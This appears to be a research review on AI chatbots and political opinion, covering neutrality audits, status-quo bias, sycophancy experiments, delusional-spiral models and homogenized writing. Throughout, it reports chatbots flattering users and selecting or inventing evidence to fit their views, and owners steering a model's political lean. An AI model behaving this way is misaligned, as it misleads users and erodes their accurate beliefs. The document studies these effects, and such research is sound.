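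A Washington Post test found almost the opposite for GPT. OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Gemini gave both left-wing and right-wing positions in more than 90% of its answers, according to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*. A Danish team asked models to take positions on statements from questionnaires for election candidates, and it also reached a harsher conclusion than the Swedish team. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) warns that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

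These audits used issues from different countries, and Sweden's political center may be well to the left of America's. They also gave the models different tasks. Asking for an opinion piece specifies a format, while requiring the model to agree or disagree forces a choice it might not otherwise make. It would be unwise to apply the neutral point from any one audit to all political conversations.

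Assistants also share a lean toward the status quo that has little to do with left and right. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo. In one scenario, a politician's staffer wants advice on a proposed rule that turbines at wind farms must pause while birds migrate, which would cut the emissions the turbines save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

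The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots. The chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so users could not avoid this tendency to favor existing plans by switching chatbots.

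Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, since change has its own drawbacks. The 24 scenarios also cover only four topics, and the same bias did not clearly appear in advice on recipes or home heating. But if the finding holds for policy questions in general, an assistant's neutral point on an issue would shift when the law changed. The same assistant could then defend the bird-migration rule in a country that has it and advise against it in one that doesn't, which would bring people's views closer together within each country but push the two countries apart.

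### The case that assistants bring opinion together

Several writers expect assistants to reverse some of the effects of social media. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which expose people to more varied accounts of the world, and converging ones, which give them a shared account. Matthews's examples of diverging technologies are the printing press and social media. The example of a converging one is American television news in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinnertime were showing one of three network newscasts. Language models seem to be a converging technology too, because they learn from very similar data and answer everyone in much the same way until a user gives them some context.

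The philosopher Dan Williams made a related argument in a March 2026 essay. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams as calling language models "a technocratising force", which shifts influence back toward experts after social media had shifted it toward the public. Williams reasons that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, so partisan or false answers would damage their product and expose the companies to lawsuits and bad publicity, whereas social media companies profit from whatever holds attention.

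Matthews gives an example of this. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok's answer was no, which displeased many of the conservatives who had asked. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers to the same questions.

The argument is most convincing for facts. Even the audit designed to find pandering got nearly the same answers on vaccines and global warming for every character, and Burn-Murdoch's chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories. The argument is weaker for policy. According to the Financial Times headline quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), language models elevate "expert consensus and moderate views", but these can conflict. Experts may agree on a policy that most voters consider radical. A moderate position may also be a compromise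 that no expert would defend, so an assistant that moves people toward the middle of public opinion may not move them toward expert opinion.

Brady and Finkel, who study polarization, write in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that they want the argument to be true but expect the opposite. Matthews is also unsure because of sycophancy, and guesses that it affects a minority of users who have given the assistant a lot of context. The tailoring audits suggest that much less context is enough for an assistant to tailor its answers. The Brazilian models adjusted as soon as the conversation showed which side the user was on, and in WildChat, ChatGPT echoed people's political vocabulary in short exchanges.

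Developers could probably reduce how much answers change with the user's politics. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, told Fortune (2025) that assistants might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. The first reply, which may be the only one a user reads, would then vary little with the user's politics.

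### Whose consensus, and whose center

Experts can be wrong, and an assistant that everyone consults would spread their mistakes to everyone. Supporters of the argument admit that the age of network news had its own problems. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) says that the shared trust of that period helped the US government wage a war based on lies. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting segregation.

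One reply is that people who don't rely on experts often rely on an influencer, whose mistakes also reach millions, and seldom reason independently from good information. Consensus can also change. A few years later, Smith could say the same things about civil disobedience without trouble. But that was because the mood of the country had changed, with help from activists and dissenting journalists. If everyone asks an assistant that reflects the current consensus, a correct minority may take longer to be heard.

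Using the political center as the standard for neutrality has a similar problem. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* argues that neutrality inherently favors the status quo and can suppress new ideas, which fits the Waterloo results. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines neutrality without referring to the center. Under this definition, an answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side approves. An answer that 60% of each side considers fair would qualify, but one that satisfies 90% of one side and 40% of the other would not.

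Researchers can measure whether both sides approve of a chatbot's answers by asking people. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. But both sides might approve of a comfortable falsehood, and nobody would insist on including a view that neither side holds yet.

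### Owners and choosy users

Companies partly decide what their assistants treat as neutral. Researchers at the University of Washington asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with the help of a standard, liberal-biased or conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a biased version leaned toward its bias. Roper argues that people who rely on language models have only replaced media owners with AI companies, which have even less interest in challenging the powerful. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns of pressure on companies to make chatbots more conservative to please the Trump administration.

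Matthews replies that even a model trained by Musk's company doesn't end up with Musk's politics. The evidence is mixed. Grok contradicted Musk's supporters about the shooting, but Burn-Murdoch and the Brazilian researchers placed it to the right of the other chatbots they tested, and the Swedish audit found that it differed from the others specifically on issues that divide left and right. An owner seems able to shift an assistant's neutral position on policy more easily than its account of well-documented facts.

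Tailoring answers to users' politics limits an owner's power to shift their opinions. If a company moves its assistant's neutral point by 10 points and uptake is 0.2, one conversation shifts each user by an extra 2 points when the slope is 0, but by only 1 point when the slope is 0.5. Removing sycophancy therefore makes the choice of neutral point matter more. Disclosure might help. The New Republic reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may count as consumer fraud.

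Users could also sort themselves between assistants, as they did between cable channels. Suppose people on the left use an assistant with a neutral point of 40, people on the right use one with a neutral point of 60, both assistants have a slope of 0.5, and uptake is 0.2. Camps at 30 and 70 would still move closer, but only to 31 and 69, compared with 32 and 68 if they shared an assistant with a neutral point of 50. Moderates at 45 and 55 would move apart, to 44.5 and 55.5. If everyone kept using their assistant and nobody was anchored to their starting opinion, the population would end up in two tight camps at 40 and 60.

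Burn-Murdoch used the YouGov data to account for current sorting, and hardliners still moved toward the center. That result could change if more partisan assistants became popular. An assistant with a neutral point of 90 and the same slope would move a conservative from 70 to 72. Williams's commercial argument suggests that such assistants will remain niche because most people also want accurate answers about their taxes and health, although a niche product can still have a large audience, as Fox News does.

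### Simulated users

Rosen-Birch's most serious objection is that one language model's response to another is weak evidence of how a person would respond. Simulated populations have failed at other tasks. In University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026), a synthetic electorate picked the wrong winner of a British by-election with four of the six models tested. The objection also applies to *AI Pandering*, because its characters were language models too, and they determined when the chatbot had agreed with them.

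How much this matters depends on what researchers use the simulated user to measure. For the slope and the neutral point, the simulated user only has to ask what a real person might ask, and researchers can check this against real conversations, as Bisbee and colleagues did with WildChat. A simulated user can't be used to measure uptake, so Burn-Murdoch had to use a figure from experiments on people.

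Experiments with real users in unscripted political conversations are the best test of the prediction that opinions converge. With a slope of 0.5 and an uptake of 0.2, a 30-point gap between Democrats and Republicans should shrink by 3 points in one conversation. Hewitt and colleagues found no such narrowing. An audit of the replies alone could not show whether this was due to sycophancy or to users being more open to replies that fit their views.

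## Chatbots that agree and chatbots that disagree: whether users move together or apart

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how sycophancy affects people's views by having them talk to more and less agreeable versions of the same chatbot across 30 different decisions. The ordinary chatbot mostly agreed with its users, yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together.

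### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026 and gave each of them ten of the 30 decisions. Some had a right answer, such as how much tax a household owes. Others depended on people's values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. None concerned parties or candidates. Each decision went as follows:

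1. Participants read the problem and said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending little or toward sending a substantial amount.
2. For about a third of the decisions, they went straight to their final choice. For the rest, they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The suggested opening message told it which way they were leaning.
3. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, had one of two sets of instructions. The ordinary set imitated ChatGPT. The more sycophantic set also told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning.
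4. Participants made their final choice.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the figure was 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann define divergence as the gap between the average choice of people who leaned up (for example, toward sending more) and that of people who leaned down. The unit in the table is the standard deviation of choices made without a chatbot.

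| Condition | Shift among people leaning up | Shift among people leaning down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of that convergence, but it didn't push people detectably further apart than having no conversation. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap narrowed on 25 of the 30 decisions, though the narrowing passed even a lenient test of significance (p < 0.10) on only ten of them. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap widened (p = 0.054).

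Few researchers expected this result. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which probably made them more pessimistic.

Some of the convergence may also be noise. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, and someone who changes their answer at random can only move to the other side, which brings the two groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with how certain people were of them, the overall effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Noise can't explain the rest, because people's errors on questions with a right answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot.

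### Why agreement can bring people together

Suppose one user is at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another is at 10. A chatbot agrees with both but more mildly, so its replies are at 75 and 25. With an uptake of 0.2, the users move to 87 and 13. The chatbot told both users they were broadly right, and the gap between them still shrank from 80 points to 74. Under the straight-line rule, this chatbot has a reply slope of 0.625 and a neutral point of 50.

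If the replies had been at 95 and 5, the users would have moved to 91 and 9. As with the audits of tailoring, counting how often a chatbot agrees doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The rule can also be used to interpret the experiment, at least roughly. It predicts that one conversation closes a share w(1 − m) of the gap, and the ordinary chatbot closed 0.21 of it. At an uptake of 0.2, the slope would have to be about zero, which doesn't fit a chatbot that gave the two groups different arguments, so uptake was probably higher. With a slope of 0.5, it would be 0.42, not far from the 37% that people moved toward their contacts' average in the calorie and candy experiments. In both cases the problem was new to people. On a political issue they had argued about for years, an uptake of 0.1 might be more realistic, and the same chatbot would then close only 5% of the gap.

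Conlon and Schwardmann suggest instead that people expect flattery and correct for it. Someone who expects a chatbot to back any plan may take lukewarm support as a warning. If so, a chatbot that flatters more than people are used to would weaken the convergence, as the extra instruction did. People who used AI tools at least weekly also converged more than less frequent users (p = 0.02), perhaps because experience teaches people to discount praise. But frequent users may instead trust chatbots more, which would also make them converge more.

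Whichever explanation is right, the content of the conversations seems to matter. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but conversation length made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and people partly determined what the chatbot talked about.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so unusually mild sycophancy can't explain the result. Average sycophancy had not risen since 2024. But this comparison covers only first replies, and a model could become more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

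### When the subject is gun control or abortion

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reached a more worrying conclusion from three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, the first experiment had 1,083 Americans talk to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the standard chatbot, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

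Attitude extremity is how far a person's view lies from the middle of the scale, in either direction. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that extremity rose by 2.68 points among people who talked to the validating chatbot and fell by 2.28 points among those who talked to the challenging one, compared with the control group. The validating chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain of their views. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

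The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In a third experiment, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a chatbot that argued for moderation with a control chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion about American aid to Ukraine.

| Experiment | Chatbot without instructions to agree | Chatbot told to agree | Compared with |
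|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap fell by 0.22 standard deviations | No detectable change in the gap | No conversation |
| Rathje and colleagues | No significant rise in extremity | Extremity rose by 2.68 points | A chat about pets |
| Walter | Not tested | No change in the gap between liberals and conservatives | The same people's earlier answers |

Two of the three experiments tested an ordinary chatbot, and it did not move people further apart in either. Only chatbots told to agree with users did, and in only one experiment. The difference between choices and political attitudes probably explains much of the remaining difference between the results. A person estimating a tax bill can learn something from almost any competent reply. But most Americans have already heard the main arguments about gun control, so an ordinary chatbot has less to add, and their answers may also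 express which side they belong to. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on subjects like gun control.

The comparison group can also change the apparent size of the effect. People who talked to the validating chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than those who talked to the challenging one, but roughly half of that difference came from the challenging chatbot making people more moderate. The same caution applies to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it. If both parties to a quarrel did this, they would presumably move further apart. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version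 of this research compared sycophantic chatbots with ones designed to avoid sycophancy, so it can't tell us whether people would have done better without a chatbot. (Sycophancy may also affect how people approach those closest to them, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.)

### Facts, flattery and confidence

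Sycophancy combines at least two things, praise for the user and a selection of facts that favors the user's side. Rathje and colleagues separated them in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the challenging one. When neither chatbot supplied facts, there was no detectable difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, too, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Removing the compliments without changing the selection of facts might therefore do little to stop attitudes from becoming more extreme.

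A selection of facts can also make people more confident without changing what they believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. If someone guesses "even numbers going up" and the real rule is just "numbers going up," more examples of rising even numbers will fit both, so the person becomes surer of the wrong rule and never sees an example that would refute it. After three rounds with an ordinary GPT model, people's confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. People who instead saw random sequences that fit the real rule discovered it about five times as often.

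Confidence also rose in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but some of the increase was deserved because people's answers had become more accurate. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they ask people only how sure they are.

Users' preferences could make chatbots more sycophantic over time, but the evidence depends on what sycophantic chatbots are compared with. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose validating chatbots over challenging ones, and saw the validating ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with increased sycophancy, and people found the increased version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. People seem to want a chatbot that validates them, but current models may already be agreeable enough.

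### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot that always argues against its user has a negative reply slope. Suppose it makes a case for 10 to the user at 90 and a case for 90 to the user at 10, a slope of −1 around a neutral point of 50. With an uptake of only 0.05, the users move to 86 and 14. A chatbot that made a case for 50 to both would move them half as far, to 88 and 12. The mildly agreeable chatbot described earlier needed an uptake of 0.2 to narrow the gap by 6 points, but the contrary one would need less than 0.04.

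Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested chatbots of this kind in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy. They then discussed the issue on which their view was most extreme with a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, that argued against them. One version was firm and direct. Another acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group talked about firefighters. (The first experiment also included a version that acknowledged people's views but didn't ask the questions.)

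The table lists issue polarization separately from feelings toward people who disagree. Issue polarization is measured as distance from the middle of the scale. The figures are differences between groups, expressed in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Reduction in issue polarization | Warmer feelings toward people who disagree | Better opinion of their character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm chatbot against control | 0.28 | | |
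| Listening chatbot against control | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Listening chatbot against firm chatbot | No detectable difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The two chatbots moderated people's positions equally well but had different effects on affective polarization. The listening chatbot made people warmer toward their opponents. Its advantage over the firm chatbot was larger than its advantage over the control group, so the firm chatbot must have made people colder, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Because the firm chatbot brought the two sides' positions closer, it would have looked like a success if only issue polarization had been measured, even though it made them like each other less.

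The shift in positions was modest, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, or about 3 points out of 100. Across all groups, answers moved about 6 points toward the middle, so a good part of the moderation would have happened anyway as each person's most extreme answer reverted to the mean.

Walter's chatbot had the narrower aim of persuading people on both sides to adopt the middle position on aid to Ukraine. The study included 811 Americans who had not started in the middle. Among those who talked to the chatbot, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points on a seven-point scale. A month later, their views were still significantly less extreme than the control group's. Affective polarization hardly changed. People said they could understand their opponents better, but they didn't like them more or see their moral values as more similar to their own.

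In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a plain list of the same arguments, and found no significant differences between the three. The much larger British experiments described earlier found conversation more persuasive than a short text, so Walter's experiment may have been too small to detect an advantage. Still, a well-chosen list of arguments seems to produce much of the effect without a chatbot.

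In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) studied 527 Americans, of whom 469 argued with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay instead. Some defended their own view, and others played devil's advocate. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who defended their own view to the chatbot moderated more than those who played devil's advocate, both in their position on the issue (by 0.20 standard deviations) and in how differently they felt about allies and opponents (by 0.21).

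This is probably because the chatbot argued against whichever side people took. Those who defended their own view heard the case against it, while devil's advocates had to come up with that case themselves. Among people defending their own view, those who argued with the chatbot moved further toward the other side than those who wrote an essay. The chatbot group also expressed less support for democratic norms, so warmer feelings and more moderate positions don't guarantee other democratic virtues. Both comparisons are uncertain because there were so few essay writers.

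Chatbots that disagree with users may weaken opinions more than chatbots that agree strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a two-wave experiment in which 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which had instructions to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that they could make people more confident. This conflicts with the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and issues, and people who already felt sure would have had little room to become surer.

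Lower confidence could matter even if nobody's position changes, because less confident people may be easier to influence later. In the earlier example of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, camps at 30 and 70 settled at 40 and 60. If a chatbot reduced the weight on people's starting opinions from 0.5 to 0.4, the camps would settle at 42 and 58. Nobody has yet tested whether losing confidence has this effect.

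The party a chatbot seems to represent also matters. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot represented either the user's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the user. Chatbots that defied expectations, by disagreeing from the user's own party or agreeing from the other, reduced polarization compared with chatbots that confirmed them. Both groups included chatbots that agreed and chatbots that disagreed, so agreement alone can't explain the difference.

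It is difficult to get people to use chatbots that disagree with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an opposing chatbot shifted people's opinions more than the other chatbots tested, but people trusted it less. Walter's participants also trusted and enjoyed the moderating chatbot less than the validating one.

### How repeated agreement can produce false certainty

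Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks, and a few of them develop delusional beliefs. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite a count of almost 300 such cases. They built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could cause such beliefs even in a user who reasons well.

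The user in the model wonders whether some claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. It is true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and voices the opposite view the other 30%.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
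3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. The letter π stands for the probability that a reply is sycophantic.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

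At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each report in favor of the claim then multiplies the user's odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. One favorable report takes the user from 50% to 60%, and a second to 69%. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as the user becoming at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more reports supporting the falsehood than opposing it.

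This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot. The chance of ever getting 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy adds a feedback loop. A user who happens to voice a doubt receives support for it, which makes them more likely to voice it again. In simulations of 100 rounds, the rate of catastrophic spirals was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so the falsehoods alone don't explain the effect.

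Restricting the chatbot to true evidence helps, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot can still choose which of its two pieces to report. At least one of the two points toward the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and at least one points toward the truth 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If every reply is sycophantic and p is the user's belief in the truth, the chance that the next report favors the truth is

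0.84p + 0.36(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this probability is 0.6, the same as for an impartial chatbot. It falls below one half when p is less than about 0.29, and the typical report then pushes the user further from the truth, even though everything the chatbot says is true. Three misleading reports at the start are enough to cross that threshold, since they lower p from 0.5 to 0.23.

The user's only mistake is to assume that the evidence is a random sample. Chandra and colleagues therefore modelled a second user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is. Spirals became much rarer, though at some levels of sycophancy they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. These informed users could detect sycophancy when the chatbot invented a lot of evidence. Selective use of true evidence was harder for them to detect and more dangerous to them.

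If a user's model of the chatbot is correct and they start at 50%, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The very high rates come from users who don't suspect sycophancy. This fits with experienced users correcting for flattery on average, though a few could still end up badly wrong.

The model probably exaggerates the danger to most people, because its user has no other source of evidence. A friend or a newspaper would supply reports that don't depend on what the user has just said. Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is between 50% and 70% for leading chatbots, but that estimate comes from tests in which researchers challenged a chatbot's answers about mathematics and medicine. Giving way to a challenge is different from choosing evidence to support a political opinion. The model is better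 evidence that spirals can happen than of how often they do.

### A narrower gap with a few people far out

In the model, users who all start undecided, at 50%, can end up at opposite extremes without talking to one another. If every reply is sycophantic and the chatbot can invent evidence, about half become nearly certain of the truth and about half become nearly certain of the falsehood. The average belief is still about 50%.

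Even the gap between camps can hide such movements if only a few people make them. Suppose half of a population starts at 30 and half at 70, and conversations with an assistant move 99% of each camp 2 points toward the middle. The remaining 1% move to 0 in the lower camp and 100 in the upper one.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the lower camp | 30 | 31.7 |
| Average of the upper camp | 70 | 68.3 |
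| Gap between the camps | 40 | 36.6 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 18.6 |
| People at 0 or 100 | None | 1% |

Every measure of spread in the table has fallen, but out of 100 million users, a million would now be at the ends of the scale. The gap would widen only if more than 6% of people spiralled. A few people with extreme beliefs can matter more than their effect on the average suggests, particularly if those beliefs lead them to stop taking medicine or threaten someone.

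Short experiments are unlikely to detect users who spiral. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, the chatbot typically replied four or five times before the subject changed. Five supportive reports would take the user in the spiralling model from 50% to 88%, well short of 99%. If one user in a thousand spirals, a sample of 1,510 people would contain one or two such users.

Counting the people who became more extreme also isn't enough to show that a chatbot increased extreme beliefs. In Walter's first experiment, some people became more extreme after talking to the moderating chatbot, but about as many did after talking to the validating one. To detect such an increase, researchers would have to follow a very large number of people through long conversations and compare the share who became much more extreme with the share in a group that didn't use the chatbot.

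## Whether users end up with the same arguments and wording

If supporters and opponents of a tax all get their reasons from the same assistant, they may have fewer arguments to offer one another when they next discuss the tax, even if they disagree as much as before.

Suppose there are 20 good arguments about the tax and each person knows three of them, picked at random. Together, a group of five then knows an average of 20 × (1 − 0.85⁵) ≈ 11 different arguments. The table shows how that number changes if everyone talks to an assistant first.

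| What the assistant does | Arguments per person | Arguments in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 11.1 |
| Replaces one of each person's arguments with the same popular one | 3 | 9.1 |
| Adds the same argument to what each person knows | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| Tells the group an argument that none of them knew | 4 | 12.1 |

In the third row, nearly everyone has learned something, but the group has gained only half an argument. The loss in the second row could matter a lot for deliberation, since participants in Deliberative Polls seem to change their minds largely because of arguments they hear from others.

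### Measuring how alike texts are

Most studies of homogenization use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the square root of a · a. Identical texts score 1. Researchers average the score over all pairs of texts to measure how alike a whole collection is.

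The same similarity score can mean very different things depending on which model computed the embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) compared random pairs of Reddit comments using three embedding models. The average similarity was 0.11 with one, 0.52 with another and 0.92 with the third. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same model.

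Length also affects the similarity score. With the third model, cutting the same comments from 150 words to 10 lowered their average similarity from 0.968 to 0.904. If people start writing longer posts, the score can rise even if the variety of their ideas hasn't changed.

### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an early test of homogenization, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI while the collection loses variety.

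Seeing one AI idea increased the similarity of writers' stories by 0.56 standard deviations. When Liu and Shu recomputed the increase with their three embedding models, they got 0.29 to 0.50. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and controlling for length reduced the effect to 0.21 (p = 0.06) with the model that had scored random Reddit comments at 0.92. The effect is probably real but smaller than it first appeared. People wrote the stories themselves, so a chatbot's prose style can't be the only cause.

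Arguments can become more alike too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions produced less diverse essays than other writers. It also describes an earlier study of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but kept the core content.

The best evidence from everyday political writing comes from the petition site Change.org. The site gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description, and Australians got the tool eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses the delay to compare petitions written with and without access to the tool. It estimates that access raised the average similarity between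 petitions by 23%, or 0.056 from a baseline of 0.240. More than half of the petitions written with access appeared to be AI-generated.

Individual petitions used a more varied vocabulary than before, but they became more similar to one another. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, which had relied on words like "stop" and "let". Petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a comment. They also became 49% longer, and Liu and Shu list this study among those where changes in length could distort the measured similarity. The change in verbs doesn't depend on embeddings, but it is evidence of more uniform wording rather than more uniform arguments.

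What becomes uniform probably depends on how much people specify when they ask an AI for help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that code submitted to competitions on the site Kaggle became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, mostly in mundane elements that contestants probably don't specify. By analogy, people who give an assistant their own reasons for opposing a tax may end up with standard wording but keep those reasons, while people who ask for "the case against the tax" also leave the choice of reasons to the assistant.

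### How varied the models' own answers are

Using several assistants would help little if they all gave similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 replies to each request from each model and report detailed results for 25 models. The average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto word for word.

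Replies to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but two replies to the same request will be more similar than that just because they share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between replies that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

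Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. The replies are very repetitive, but people have also used this metaphor since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models' metaphors are less varied than those of the people whose writing they learned from.

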